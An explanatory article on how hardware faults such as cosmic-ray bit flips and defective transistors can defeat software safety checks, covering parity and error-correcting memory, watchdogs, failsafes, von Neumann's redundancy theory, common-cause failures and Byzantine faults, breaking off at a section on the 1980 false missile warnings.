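# Hardware faults that defeat software safety measures, and how far stacked failsafes can reduce the risk

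## How a faulty component can defeat a safety check

Many machines rely on software safety checks to keep them within safe limits. The program in a boiler controller shuts off the burner when the water temperature exceeds a maximum, and the program in an infusion pump does much the same with the dose. The instructions and numbers in these programs are stored in memory chips and handled by a processor. Both are made of transistors, tiny electrical switches whose states represent 0s and 1s, and a large modern chip has billions of them. If a transistor gives the wrong value at the wrong moment, a safety check can allow the unsafe condition it was written to prevent, even if its program contains no mistakes.

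Attackers can cause such faults deliberately, but they also happen by accident given enough time and enough chips. Engineers guard against them by adding extra bits that reveal a corrupted number, timers that restart a stalled program, second processors, and switches that cut the power. Whether designers can make failure as unlikely as they want by adding more safeguards, as has long been claimed, depends on how the parts fail and on which faults each safeguard misses.

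### How a transistor comes to give a wrong value

Particles from outside the silicon cause some wrong values. Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere produce showers of neutrons, some of which reach the ground, and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) explains that a charged particle leaves a trail of charge in the silicon directly, while a neutron does so through the secondary ions it knocks loose. If enough of that charge collects where a transistor holds a bit, a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a bit flip, or a single event upset when one particle causes it. The circuit isn't damaged, and it will correctly store the next value the program writes there.

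Low voltage makes bit flips easier because less charge separates a 0 from a 1. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) describes how IBM researchers tested this between 1987 and 1990. At an underground site in Kansas City, where rock kept out cosmic rays, memory chips at full voltage gave no errors in nine months. When the researchers lowered the voltage by 0.4 volts, alpha particles from the chips' own materials began to cause errors, and the error rate rose steeply as they lowered it further.

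Other wrong values come from defects or wear in the chip. Factories test each chip only briefly, because test time costs money, and some defective chips get through. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from operators of large data centres that roughly one device in a thousand has a defect that causes silent data corruption, a wrong result that triggers no hardware or software alarm. A processor reads its circuits at the ticks of a clock, and a worn or marginal transistor can delay a signal past the tick, so that the processor reads a wrong value. A chip with such a fault can work perfectly on a test bench and still make errors under load, because these faults tend to appear only at certain voltages or clock frequencies (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-PRISM*).

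A transient fault gives a wrong value once and does no lasting damage, so rewriting the value corrects it. A permanent fault is a lasting defect in a component, whether or not it shows on every use, and it remains until somebody replaces the part. An intermittent fault is a permanent fault that gives wrong values only some of the time. Some authors, however, count transient faults as intermittent.

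Intermittent faults are the hardest to find, and a simulation by Vavelidou and colleagues shows that even a permanent defect can produce errors that come and go. They fixed one control signal in a small open-source processor at 1, so that the processor always treated an instruction's first operand as ready. Then they ran the same multiplication twice in a row on the same numbers. The first multiplication started before its operand had arrived from memory and used a zero instead. The operand had arrived by the time the second one ran, so the answer was correct. A self-test resembling the second multiplication would miss the defect. The team found similar behaviour in the defective servers it analysed. Only one repeated its errors in a test of a single instruction, and the others needed longer sequences, in some cases a whole program.

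### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms for the steps by which a wrong value in a transistor can lead to an accident. A fault is the cause, such as a particle strike or a worn transistor. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system's outward behaviour departs from what it should do. In the boiler, the fault is a particle striking a memory cell, the error is the wrong temperature limit now stored there, and the failure is the burner later staying lit when it should go out. The chain can continue, because the failure of one component acts as a fault in whatever depends on it.

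Most bit flips never go on to defeat a safety check. The program may overwrite the wrong value before reading it, never read it at all, or multiply it by zero. The flip may also land in a part of the chip that the program doesn't use. The effect depends on which bit flips, too. In the format that computers use for fractional numbers, a flip among the exponent bits can change a value by orders of magnitude, while one among the lowest digits changes it only slightly. In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) ran an image classifier on an AMD chip in a neutron beam and scaled the results to an altitude of 40,000 feet. They estimated that the classifier would fail there every 4 months on average, but only every 87 months if wrong values that left the classification correct were not counted. About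 95% of the failures therefore left the classification correct.

That is less reassuring for a safety check than for an image classifier. The boiler's limit affects the outcome only when the water gets too hot, which may happen once a year or never. Until then, a check with a corrupted limit stays silent, just as a working one would. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a detecting mechanism can itself fail in two ways, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. Operators notice false alarms, but a check that can no longer raise an alarm gives them no sign that it is broken.

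### Three routes past a check

The simplest way for a faulty component to defeat a safety check is to change the stored limit. Suppose the limit is 100, stored in memory as the eight bits 01100100. From left to right, the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so this is 64 + 32 + 4. If the leftmost bit flips, the memory holds 11100100, which is 228. The check then accepts a reading of 150, even though every instruction has run correctly.

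Flips of the other seven bits give limits of 36, 68, 116, 108, 96, 102 and 101. Five of the eight flips therefore loosen the limit, one of them badly, and three tighten it, which would cause false alarms. These results depend on the number format the programmer chose. If the program treats the byte as a signed number, flipping the leftmost bit turns 100 into −28, and the check stops even a reading of zero. A flip in the sensor reading, or a defective processor that gets the comparison wrong, can do the same damage as a flip in the limit.

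A check can also fail to run. The processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register, and a flipped bit there can make it skip the check. Corruption in the operating system's list of tasks can stop one task while the others keep running. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* (2014), an essay on safety-critical software in cars, describes a task that periodically computes the angle for a motor. If that task stops, the motor may hold the last angle it received, and unless another task monitors the stopped one, the machine keeps running on a command that is no longer updated.

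In the remaining case, the fault occurs after the check has run. For example, the program correctly compares 150 with 100 and writes a 1 for "stop", but the bit flips to 0 before the burner's circuit reads it. Or the program approves a motor command of 90, and a bit flip on the way to the motor changes it to 218. Moving the check closer to the motor shortens the path where this can happen but does not eliminate it.

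A second program that monitors the safety check helps against many faults, but it usually runs on the same chip, with the same memory, clock and power supply. Designers call part of a system a fault containment region if its faults cannot spread outside it and outside faults cannot reach it. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* treats the whole chip as one such region and concludes that no safeguard inside it can catch every way the chip might fail. The argument is conservative because it assumes the worst possible behaviour from a faulty chip, and most faults are milder. A weaker assumption is hard to defend for a system that can kill people, because nobody can list all the ways a billion transistors might fail.

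### What the common detectors catch and miss

The oldest protection for stored numbers is parity. The memory keeps one extra bit with each number and sets it so that the total count of 1s is even. The limit 01100100 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. After the flip to 11100100, the total including the parity bit is five, which is odd, so the hardware raises an alarm. Parity does not show which bit changed, so it cannot be used to repair the error. It also misses any even number of flips. If the two leftmost bits both flip, the limit becomes 10100100, or 164, but the count of 1s is unchanged and the hardware raises no alarm.

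Error-correcting memory uses several parity bits that cover overlapping groups of bits. In the smallest textbook version, seven positions hold four data bits and three parity bits. The first parity check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. The checks have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the values of the failed checks add up to the position to repair, in this case 6. Two flips can defeat this scheme. Flips at positions 3 and 5 also make the second and third checks fail, so the hardware would change the correct bit at position 6. Designers therefore add an eighth bit, a parity bit for the whole group. After two flips, the overall parity is still even but at least one of the smaller checks fails. No single flip can produce this combination, so the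 hardware can report that two bits are wrong, although it cannot locate them.

An error-correcting code of this type can correct one wrong bit, but it can only detect two. Three wrong bits can look like one, and the hardware then changes a correct bit and records a successful repair. Errors that are detected but not corrected also cause problems, because they leave the computer with a number it must not use. On some supercomputers, a double-bit memory error can end an entire AI training job, according to *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

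Multiple flips matter mainly because one particle can upset several neighbouring cells. In the IBM tests, O'Gorman and colleagues saw up to five wrong bits from a single event, always on adjacent lines of the chip. Manufacturers respond by spreading the bits of each number across the chip, so that neighbouring cells belong to different numbers and each number has at most one flipped bit. In AMD's own radiation tests of the chip described earlier, which Agiakatsikas and colleagues cite, this layout made 99.99 per cent of such events correctable. Error-correcting memory cannot detect that a number was already wrong when it arrived, so a defective processor that computes a wrong sum will store it with valid check bits.

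A checksum extends the idea to a larger block, such as a table of limits or a message between two computers. The sender computes a number from all the data and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. A simple sum misses errors that cancel out, such as one entry rising by 8 while another falls by 8. Stronger formulas make such misses rare, but no formula can detect data corrupted before the first computation or after the last comparison.

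A watchdog timer detects programs that have stopped running. It is a counter, preferably in separate hardware, that counts down and restarts the processor if it reaches zero. A working program resets the counter at regular intervals, so it reaches zero only if the resets stop. Because the timer detects only missing resets, it misses a program that computes wrong results but still sends resets on time. It also misses a program whose safety check has stopped while the task that sends the resets is still running. Designers can catch the stopped safety check by requiring every task to confirm that it is running before the counter is reset, but this does not detect wrong results.

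### The direction in which a part fails

Each of these detectors raises an alarm or forces a restart, and something must then put the machine into a safe condition. A failsafe is a mechanism that keeps a system in a safe state, or brings it to one, when another part fails. The classic example is a gas valve that a spring holds shut and an electric current holds open. If the controller fails, the wire breaks or the fuse blows, the current stops and the spring closes the valve. If the valve instead needed current to close, it would have the same number of parts and might fail equally often, but each of those faults would leave the gas flowing. A valve for cooling water should open when the current stops, because the danger there is losing the flow.

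The effect of a fault in a software safety signal can depend on which value the fault produces. If a steady 1 on a wire means "permission to run", a broken wire that reads as 0 stops the machine, but a transistor stuck at 1 leaves the permission signal on permanently. Some designs require the signal to keep alternating between 0 and 1, and stop the machine if it sticks at either value.

All this assumes that a safe state exists. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a fail-halt system, which fails only by stopping, from a fail-safe one, whose failures have only minor consequences. A boiler that fails only by stopping is nearly fail-safe, but an aircraft in flight is not, because its flight controls have to keep working. Its designer therefore has to include enough spare equipment for them to continue after a fault.

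Failsafes also break, often long before anyone needs them. If a valve has a spring that moves it when the current stops, the spring can rust through with no effect while the current flows. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* argues that a vehicle with an undetected fault in its backup carries the same risk as one that never had a backup, so a designer has to consider both the chance that a fault occurs and the time until somebody finds it.

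### Failure rates, altitude and fleets

Engineers measure chip failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. A device with a rate of 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years. If the rate stays constant, the device has about an 8 per cent chance of failing within ten years of continuous use.

Field measurements of particle strikes go back half a century. During a 1976 trial of the first Cray-1 supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, parity bits flagged 152 memory errors in 910 hours, or one every six hours. Nobody knew the cause at the time. In *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground*, Normand, Wert and colleagues (2010) calculated how sensitive to neutrons the memory must have been to produce the observed error rate. Their result was within about a factor of two of laboratory measurements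 on similar chips. Because of its altitude, Los Alamos has about six times the neutron flux of New York.

The evidence from sea level is clearer. In 1992 IBM ran 864 commercial 4-megabit memory chips in East Fishkill, New York, and counted 24 errors in 4.036 million device-hours, or 5,950 FIT per chip. The researchers then moved the same chips into a vault under about 20 metres of rock and saw no errors in 5.066 million device-hours, so O'Gorman and colleagues attribute practically all of the first 24 to cosmic rays. After adjusting for the altitude of Los Alamos, the 1992 error rate per bit was roughly 250 times lower than the Cray-1's. Computers have since come to hold far more bits, which has offset much of that improvement.

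The error rate rises quickly with altitude. In an earlier IBM experiment from 1983 to 1988, which used a different chip, cosmic rays caused more than ten times as many errors at 3.1 kilometres, in Leadville, Colorado, as at sea level. Agiakatsikas and colleagues scaled their beam measurements to flight altitudes and estimated that the programmable part of the AMD chip would suffer one upset in 904 months at sea level in New York and one in 1.81 months at 40,000 feet. Solar storms raise the rate further. The University of Surrey estimates that at the peak of the storm of 11 November 2025 the rate in aircraft memory could have reached about 60 flips per hour per gigabyte, though this figure was calculated rather than measured on board.

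Failure rates that look negligible for one device add up across many. If 10,000 devices each have a rate of 1,000 FIT (failures per billion hours), one of them will fail every 100 hours on average. *How Often Will Random Faults Kill Someone?* applies this calculation to cars. It takes from the engineering literature a rate of 10,000 to 100,000 FIT for transient faults in one component and supposes that one fault in fifty is dangerous, which gives 0.2 to 2 dangerous faults per million hours. A fleet of a million cars that each run for an hour a day should therefore expect between one dangerous fault every five days and two a day for each such component.

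Those inputs are rough. They cover voltage surges and other disturbances as well as particles, and they are higher than the 5,950 FIT that IBM measured for cosmic rays alone. Even a rate a hundred times lower would produce a dangerous fault in that fleet every 50 to 500 days.

Protective hardware can change these numbers substantially. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports a neutron-beam test of a fault-tolerant chip with three processor cores that run the same program in step. The test recorded 18,786 memory errors, 13 correctable disagreements among the cores, and no unrecoverable faults. From this, the paper infers a mean time to failure at ground level of more than 1.06 million years. The figure covers only faults caused by neutrons, not worn transistors or design mistakes. It is still consistent with up to about one failure a year among a million such chips running continuously.

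## Von Neumann's proposal for reliable machines made of unreliable parts

The three-core chip that survived the neutron beam relies on majority voting, which the mathematician John von Neumann analysed in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. Princeton University Press published the lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), in 1956. Von Neumann concluded that even when every part of a machine sometimes errs, a designer can make the probability of a wrong final answer as small as they like, given enough spare parts and some assumptions about how the parts fail. The arithmetic is simple when failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another no more likely.

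### Two formulas for independent failures

Suppose a boiler has two failsafes, each of which can by itself shut off the burner, and each has probability p of being broken when the water overheats. If their failures are independent, the probability that both are broken is p², and with n failsafes the probability that all are broken is pⁿ. For p = 0.001, that is one in a million for two failsafes and one in a billion for three. Because p is less than 1, adding enough failsafes brings pⁿ below any target above zero.

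However, if any single failsafe can stop the burner, each can also stop it by mistake, so n failsafes cause about n times as many needless shutdowns as one. Extra shutdowns are tolerable in a boiler but not in an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working.

Triple modular redundancy guards against both kinds of mistake. Three units do the same computation, and a voter passes on the majority result. For an output of one bit, the result is wrong if at least two units are wrong. There are three possible pairs, and each pair is wrong while the remaining unit is right with probability p²(1 − p). All three are wrong with probability p³. The total is

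3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, this is about 0.000003, roughly 330 times lower than the failure probability of a single unit. Five units with a majority vote would fail with a probability of about 10p³, or one in a hundred million.

Voting helps only if each unit is right more often than wrong. The trio is wrong less often than a single unit when 3p² − 2p³ is less than p, which rearranges to (1 − p)(1 − 2p) > 0. For p between 0 and 1, this holds only when p is below one half. At exactly one half the vote changes nothing, and if each unit is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8 per cent of the time.

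Even good hardware can reach that limit, because p grows with time if nobody replaces broken units. At a constant 1,000 FIT, an unrepaired trio has a 2 per cent chance of failing within ten years of continuous use, against about 8 per cent for one unit. After 79 years, p reaches one half, and from then on the trio is more likely to have failed than a single unit. The trio's average lifetime is 95 years, against 114 for one unit. Repairing broken units preserves the trio's early advantage.

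### The voter can fail too

Both formulas leave out the part that combines the results. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) included imperfect voting circuits in their analysis of triple modular redundancy for computers. If the voter fails with probability v, the system fails with a probability of about v + 3p². With p = 0.001 and v = 0.0001, that is 0.000103. Even perfect units would only lower it to 0.0001, because the system can't be more reliable than its voter.

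Von Neumann noticed that the same limit applies to any machine whose output comes from a single component, since the machine can't be more reliable than that component. The resulting minimum failure rate is often low, because a voter for one bit needs only a few logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits, while a processor may contain billions of transistors.

A designer can also use three voters, each feeding one of the three units in the next stage. If one voter fails, it gives a wrong value to only one unit, and the next vote removes the error. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the difficulty to the question of who will watch the watchman, because the parts that vote on the voters' outputs are also unreliable. At the end of the chain, the machine must still combine three outputs into one action. Some machines can do this mechanically.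 For example, two gas valves in series, each with its own controller, stop the gas if either one closes, so no electronic voter is needed.

Von Neumann worked out what happens when votes follow one another through a large network. His basic part was a majority organ, a gate with three inputs that outputs the value at least two of them have. Let ε be the probability that the organ itself errs, and let η be the probability that any one input is wrong. If the three inputs should all be the same and their errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability

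ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

This is the formula for triple modular redundancy with the voter's own errors added. The output error becomes the input error of the next organ. If ε is below one sixth, the error settles at a level that is close to ε when ε is small. Organs that err 0.5 per cent of the time keep the error at about 0.51 per cent, and organs that err 8 per cent of the time keep it at about 10 per cent. If ε is one sixth or more, the error climbs towards one half however good the original inputs were, and at one half the output carries no information about the right answer.

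In a real network, some organs must compute with different values instead of voting on three copies of the same one, and their input errors can add up rather than cancel. Von Neumann's proof allowed for this by alternating computation with voting, which lowered the limit on ε from one sixth to 0.73 per cent. The construction also triples the number of organs for every step between input and output. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ of them, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe. Even then, the organs' own unreliability would limit its accuracy.

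### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann removed the floor on the error rate with a different construction, which he called multiplexing. He replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires that are all meant to carry the same bit. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7 per cent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few wrong wires no longer matter, and no single component determines the value of a bundle.

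Von Neumann's design replaces each gate with N gates working in parallel, each of which takes one wire from every input bundle. If 4 per cent of the wires in each of two input bundles are wrong, nearly 8 per cent of the output wires may be wrong, which is past the limit. A restoring stage must therefore follow each operation to bring the wires in the bundle back towards agreement.

In the version with majority organs, each organ in the restoring stage takes three wires from the bundle and outputs their majority value. If a share α of the incoming wires is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is about 3α² − 2α³. One restoring stage reduces an error level of 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, and a second reduces it to 0.23 per cent. The organs themselves sometimes malfunction, so the level never reaches zero, but the design only requires it to stay below 7 per cent.

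The formula assumes that the wires carrying wrong signals are scattered at random. Von Neumann therefore scrambled the order of the wires between stages, so that wires sharing a recent source would not meet again at the same organ. Without the scrambling, a loop of organs could feed a mistake back to itself and preserve it. He suggested a specific scrambling and gave reasons to expect it to work, but did not prove it.

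For his numerical results he used NAND gates, which output a 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to make any logic circuit. If each gate errs at least 1.07 per cent of the time, the risk of malfunction stays above a fixed level however large the bundle is. Below that limit, larger bundles reduce the risk very quickly. The table shows results for gates that err once in 200 operations. Michael Godfrey of Stanford University, who edited the lectures in 2010, found an error in one of the formulas and recalculated the values.

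| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction, von Neumann's figures | Godfrey's recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 2.98 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.68 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.10 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.90 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.20 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.52 × 10⁻²³ |

The risk falls so steeply because chance variations matter less in a large bundle. The average share of wrong wires doesn't depend on the bundle's size, but the typical deviation from that average is inversely proportional to the square root of N. A malfunction requires a deviation of about two standard deviations with 1,000 wires, and 6.2 with 10,000.

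Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second. For the computer to average eight hours between errors, no more than one in 1.4 × 10¹³ operations could malfunction, which requires about 14,000 wires per bundle. Using 17,500 wires per bundle would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable with only 25 per cent more hardware.

However, each original gate needs 3N gates, N to compute and 2N to restore, so the 2,500 tubes would become about 105 million. Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of his day. A large modern chip has more transistors than that, but those transistors err far less often than once in 200 operations, so three copies or an error-correcting code are usually enough and require much less extra hardware.

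Von Neumann had hoped the theory might also explain how brains work reliably with unreliable nerve cells. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the outcome because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

### Relays and the later thresholds

In the year von Neumann's lectures appeared in print, Edward Moore and Claude Shannon published a method that needed less hardware. It was for relays, which are switches that close a contact when current flows through a coil. A relay can fail by staying open when it should close or closing when it should stay open. Two contacts in series protect against one that is stuck closed, because current passes only if both close, while two in parallel protect against one that is stuck open. Each arrangement makes the other kind of failure more likely.

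Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, combined the two. In a simple case, two branches run in parallel, each with two contacts in series. If each contact is closed with probability x, the network is closed with probability 1 − (1 − x²)². If each relay wrongly stays open 1 per cent of the time and wrongly closes 1 per cent of the time, the network wrongly stays open 0.04 per cent of the time and wrongly closes 0.02 per cent of the time. Replacing each of the four contacts with another network of four uses sixteen relays and lowers both figures to less than one in a million.

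Larger networks can use much worse relays, but energising the coil must still make some difference to whether the contact closes. Otherwise no arrangement of contacts could recover the signal. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* therefore goes too far in describing the method as suitable for completely random switches. The paper puts the method's redundancy at 100 to 1,000 times less than that of schemes built from gates. The method needs no voter because the wiring combines the contacts, but the proof assumes that the wiring is perfect and the relays fail independently.

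*Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) recounts how Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller, followed by William Evans and Leonard Schulman, later found sharp limits on the noise that gates with an odd number of inputs can tolerate. These results concern formulas, networks in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. For three-input gates, the limit is von Neumann's one sixth. If the noise is below the limit, a designer can build a formula for any function and keep the error below a fixed level under one half, but at or above the limit this is impossible for some functions.

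The limit depends on how many inputs each gate has. For two inputs it is about 8.9 per cent, and *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proves that formulas also fail exactly at the limit. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to larger majority gates. With five inputs, for example, a vote reduces errors if the gate itself errs less than about 23 per cent of the time.

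In these theorems, "reliable" means only that the final error probability stays under some level below one half. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) points out that repeating the whole computation n times and taking a majority vote makes this error fall exponentially with n. The final vote must be reliable, however, because the overall error cannot fall below the voter's own. Gács (1986) notes that information decays wherever a machine stores it, so the machine must actively maintain it throughout the computation.

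Ordinary chips make errors far less often than these limits allow. Even the memory chips in IBM's sea-level tests gave a wrong bit only once in many years. In practice, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that parts fail independently of one another.

### When failures share a cause

The boiler's two failsafes may share a power supply or a hot cabinet, or the same technician may have set both limits wrongly. Engineers call the resulting failures common-cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as failures of multiple components from shared root causes. Kopetz (2004) warns designers about shared power supplies, clocks and electrical earthing in particular. Programs written by separate teams can also contain the same mistakes, and safeguards for AI systems may share blind spots.

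The beta-factor model is the simplest way to include common causes in the calculation. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, it attributes a share β of each component's failure rate to common causes and the rest to independent ones. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every unit in the group at once, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. For n failsafes, the probability that all of them fail is then approximately

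βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose again that p = 0.001, and let β be 5 per cent. The common part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The independent part for two failsafes is 0.00095 squared, or about 0.0000009. The probability that both fail is therefore about 0.000051, roughly fifty times the one in a million that independence would give. Adding failsafes does not change the common part, so even a hundred would all fail with probability 0.00005. A third failsafe reduces the independent part to less than one in a billion, which lowers the total by less than 2 per cent.

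The reason is that each broken failsafe is evidence that the others are broken too. In this example, any failsafe has a 0.1 per cent chance of being broken. If one is broken, the chance that a second is also broken is about 5 per cent. If two are broken, they almost certainly have a common cause, and the chance that a third is broken is about 98 per cent.

Common-cause failures also weaken voting. With p = 0.001 and β at 5 per cent, triple modular redundancy fails with a probability of about 0.000053 instead of 0.000003. Redundancy is still worth having, since a single unit would fail with probability 0.001, but the designer gains more by separating the units than by adding another. Lowering β from 5 to 1 per cent reduces the probability that two failsafes both fail to about 0.000011, nearly five times lower than adding a third would. Designers commonly lower β by using separate power supplies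 and different types of sensor.

Engineers in the nuclear industry did much of the early work on these models. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. Punnekkat and colleagues observe that the beta-factor model has since become the usual choice in many industries because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

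The beta-factor model can underestimate the benefit of a third unit, because a real common cause may disable two units and spare the third, particularly if the third is of a different design. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching material covers variants that allow for this, such as the multiple beta-factor model. Finding the right value of β is a larger problem. In the IAEA's framework, common-cause events represent dependencies whose mechanisms engineers have not included in their model of the plant. Estimating β therefore means quantifying the effect of causes that nobody has described individually, and the data are sparse because such failures are rare.

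### What "arbitrarily unlikely" assumes

Von Neumann's result is valid, but it applies only to machines that meet its conditions. Besides an unlimited supply of parts, it needs the following:

1. Each component's failure probability stays below the limit for the design, whatever the inputs, the temperature or the component's age. Von Neumann assumed one constant probability for all components and called this unrealistic.
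2. Failures are independent. A weaker condition can be enough in suitable designs: each component's failure probability stays below a fixed limit, whatever else has already failed. Von Neumann described a condition of this kind as more realistic, but he did not use it in his proof. The beta-factor example violates it, because the probability rises from 0.1 to 98 per cent as other units fail.
3. Broken parts do not accumulate. An error in von Neumann's model affects one operation, like a transient fault. Permanent faults build up, and a bundle with enough dead wires will malfunction however large it is.
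4. The original design is correct. Multiplexing reproduces the function of the circuit it starts from, so if the program shuts off the burner at the wrong temperature, the bundles will do so very reliably.
5. The result can reach the outside world without passing through a single unreliable part.
6. All the copies start from the same, correct input.

The formula pⁿ also depends on most of these conditions. The value of p can be one half or more, because one working failsafe is enough, but each failsafe must be able to stop the machine alone. Adding failsafes must also not make the existing ones worse, for example through extra wiring that can short-circuit.

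Designers can meet some of these conditions almost perfectly. Regular tests and repairs limit the build-up of broken parts, and valves in series avoid a single final voter. Independence is harder because, if two units should fail together only once in a million years, never having seen them do so is weak evidence that they are independent. Identical inputs are also hard to guarantee, because a single fault can make the three units receive different values even when they are all connected to one sensor.

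### Faults that look different to different receivers

A Byzantine fault occurs when a faulty unit shows different values to different receivers. The name comes from a thought experiment about generals of the Byzantine army who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who send contradictory messages. A machine can produce such contradictions without any intent to deceive. One receiver can read a voltage halfway between 0 and 1 as a 0 while another reads it as a 1, because no two receivers are exactly alike.

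Suppose three controllers vote on whether to stop a boiler, and the water is very close to its limit. Controller A's sensor reads slightly above the limit, so A votes to stop. B's reads slightly below, so B votes to run. C is faulty, and its vote reaches A as "stop" and B as "run". A therefore counts two votes to stop, while B counts two to run. A and B are both working properly and have each taken a correct majority vote, yet they reach opposite decisions.

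Three controllers can't resolve contradictory votes by relaying the votes they received. If A reports that C voted to stop, but C sent B a different vote, B can't determine whether A or C is faulty. Adding a fourth controller solves this if the controllers relay each vote to one another. When C sends contradictory votes, the other three exchange what they received, and all of them take the majority of the same three reports. When C relays a healthy controller's vote wrongly, two correct reports outweigh the false one.

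The number of units a designer needs thus depends on how those units can fail. Kopetz gives the rule for tolerating k faulty units. If a faulty unit goes silent, k + 1 units are enough, because any value that arrives is correct. If it can send a wrong value but sends the same one to every receiver, a majority vote needs 2k + 1 units. If it can behave in any way, the designer needs 3k + 1. Tolerating a single faulty unit therefore takes two, three or four units in these three cases, respectively.

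Kevin Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, has collected examples of such faults in real systems. *Cosmic Ray(?) Bit Flip* (Driscoll, 2021), a message to a system safety mailing list, describes a chip that connected a computer to a shared data bus. Researchers exposed the chip to radiation during a test, and it kept causing Byzantine failures after they removed the source, until it was reset. One particle had flipped a bit in the register that set the bus speed, so the chip transmitted at a slightly different speed from the others. The clocks of the other computers also differed slightly, within normal manufacturing tolerances, so some could still read the messages and others couldn't. As a result, the computers repeatedly ended up with inconsistent information.

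This transient fault had lasting effects because nothing rewrote the register until the reset. A checksum could not have prevented the disagreement, because the chip sent messages with the right contents at the wrong speed.

The example closely resembles tests of TTP/C, a data bus designed for cars that steer or brake electronically. *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (2003) describes experiments on groups of four and five computers, in which researchers bombarded one computer's bus chip with heavy ions. The resulting faults could disrupt the healthy computers and endanger the whole group. According to NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of system failures, corrupted timing registers made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late, so computers with fast clocks accepted an early message that those with slow clocks rejected.

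A safeguard on the bus made matters worse. To keep the computers consistent, it stopped them from communicating if they disagreed about whether a message was valid. One badly timed message could therefore split the healthy computers into two groups. Those in the smaller group were supposed to stop transmitting, which works if the fault is brief. In several tests, though, the faulty chip stayed active and kept splitting the remaining computers until the system failed. These tests were among many thousands run under deliberate radiation, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it would happen in a car.

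NASA also describes a case outside the laboratory. On 13 May 2008, while crews were loading fuel for the Space Shuttle mission STS-124, one of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During the investigation the remaining two also began to disagree, so that no two of the four computers had the same data.

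A diode had cracked in a unit that sent data to the shuttle's four computers, all of which were working properly. The crack weakened some of the bits on the bus. The least sensitive receiver lost those bits first, and the others followed as the crack widened. A rule that shuts down whichever computer disagrees with the majority would have removed working computers one by one and left the broken diode in place. Four computers are enough in principle to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's designers had not written the fault-handling programs to cope with this kind of disagreement.

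Later TTP/C chips protect their registers with parity and keep their internal instructions in memory that a particle is less likely to corrupt. A separate device on the bus, called a central guardian, can also deal with slightly mistimed messages, but designers then have to test how the guardian itself can fail. For crewed spacecraft, NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) advises designers to define their fault containment regions and state a failure hypothesis, which lists the faults the system must survive. Reviewers can then check the number of computers, and the way they exchange data, against those faults.

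## The failed chip behind the false missile warnings of June 1980

In the American missile warning system, as in the shuttle, one faulty part gave different receivers different data. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a failed chip caused military displays to show Soviet missiles heading for the United States, at one point 2,020 of them. Bomber crews started their engines on both days. Officers worked out within minutes that the reports were false, mainly because the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack showed nothing.

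### A test message in the format of an attack warning

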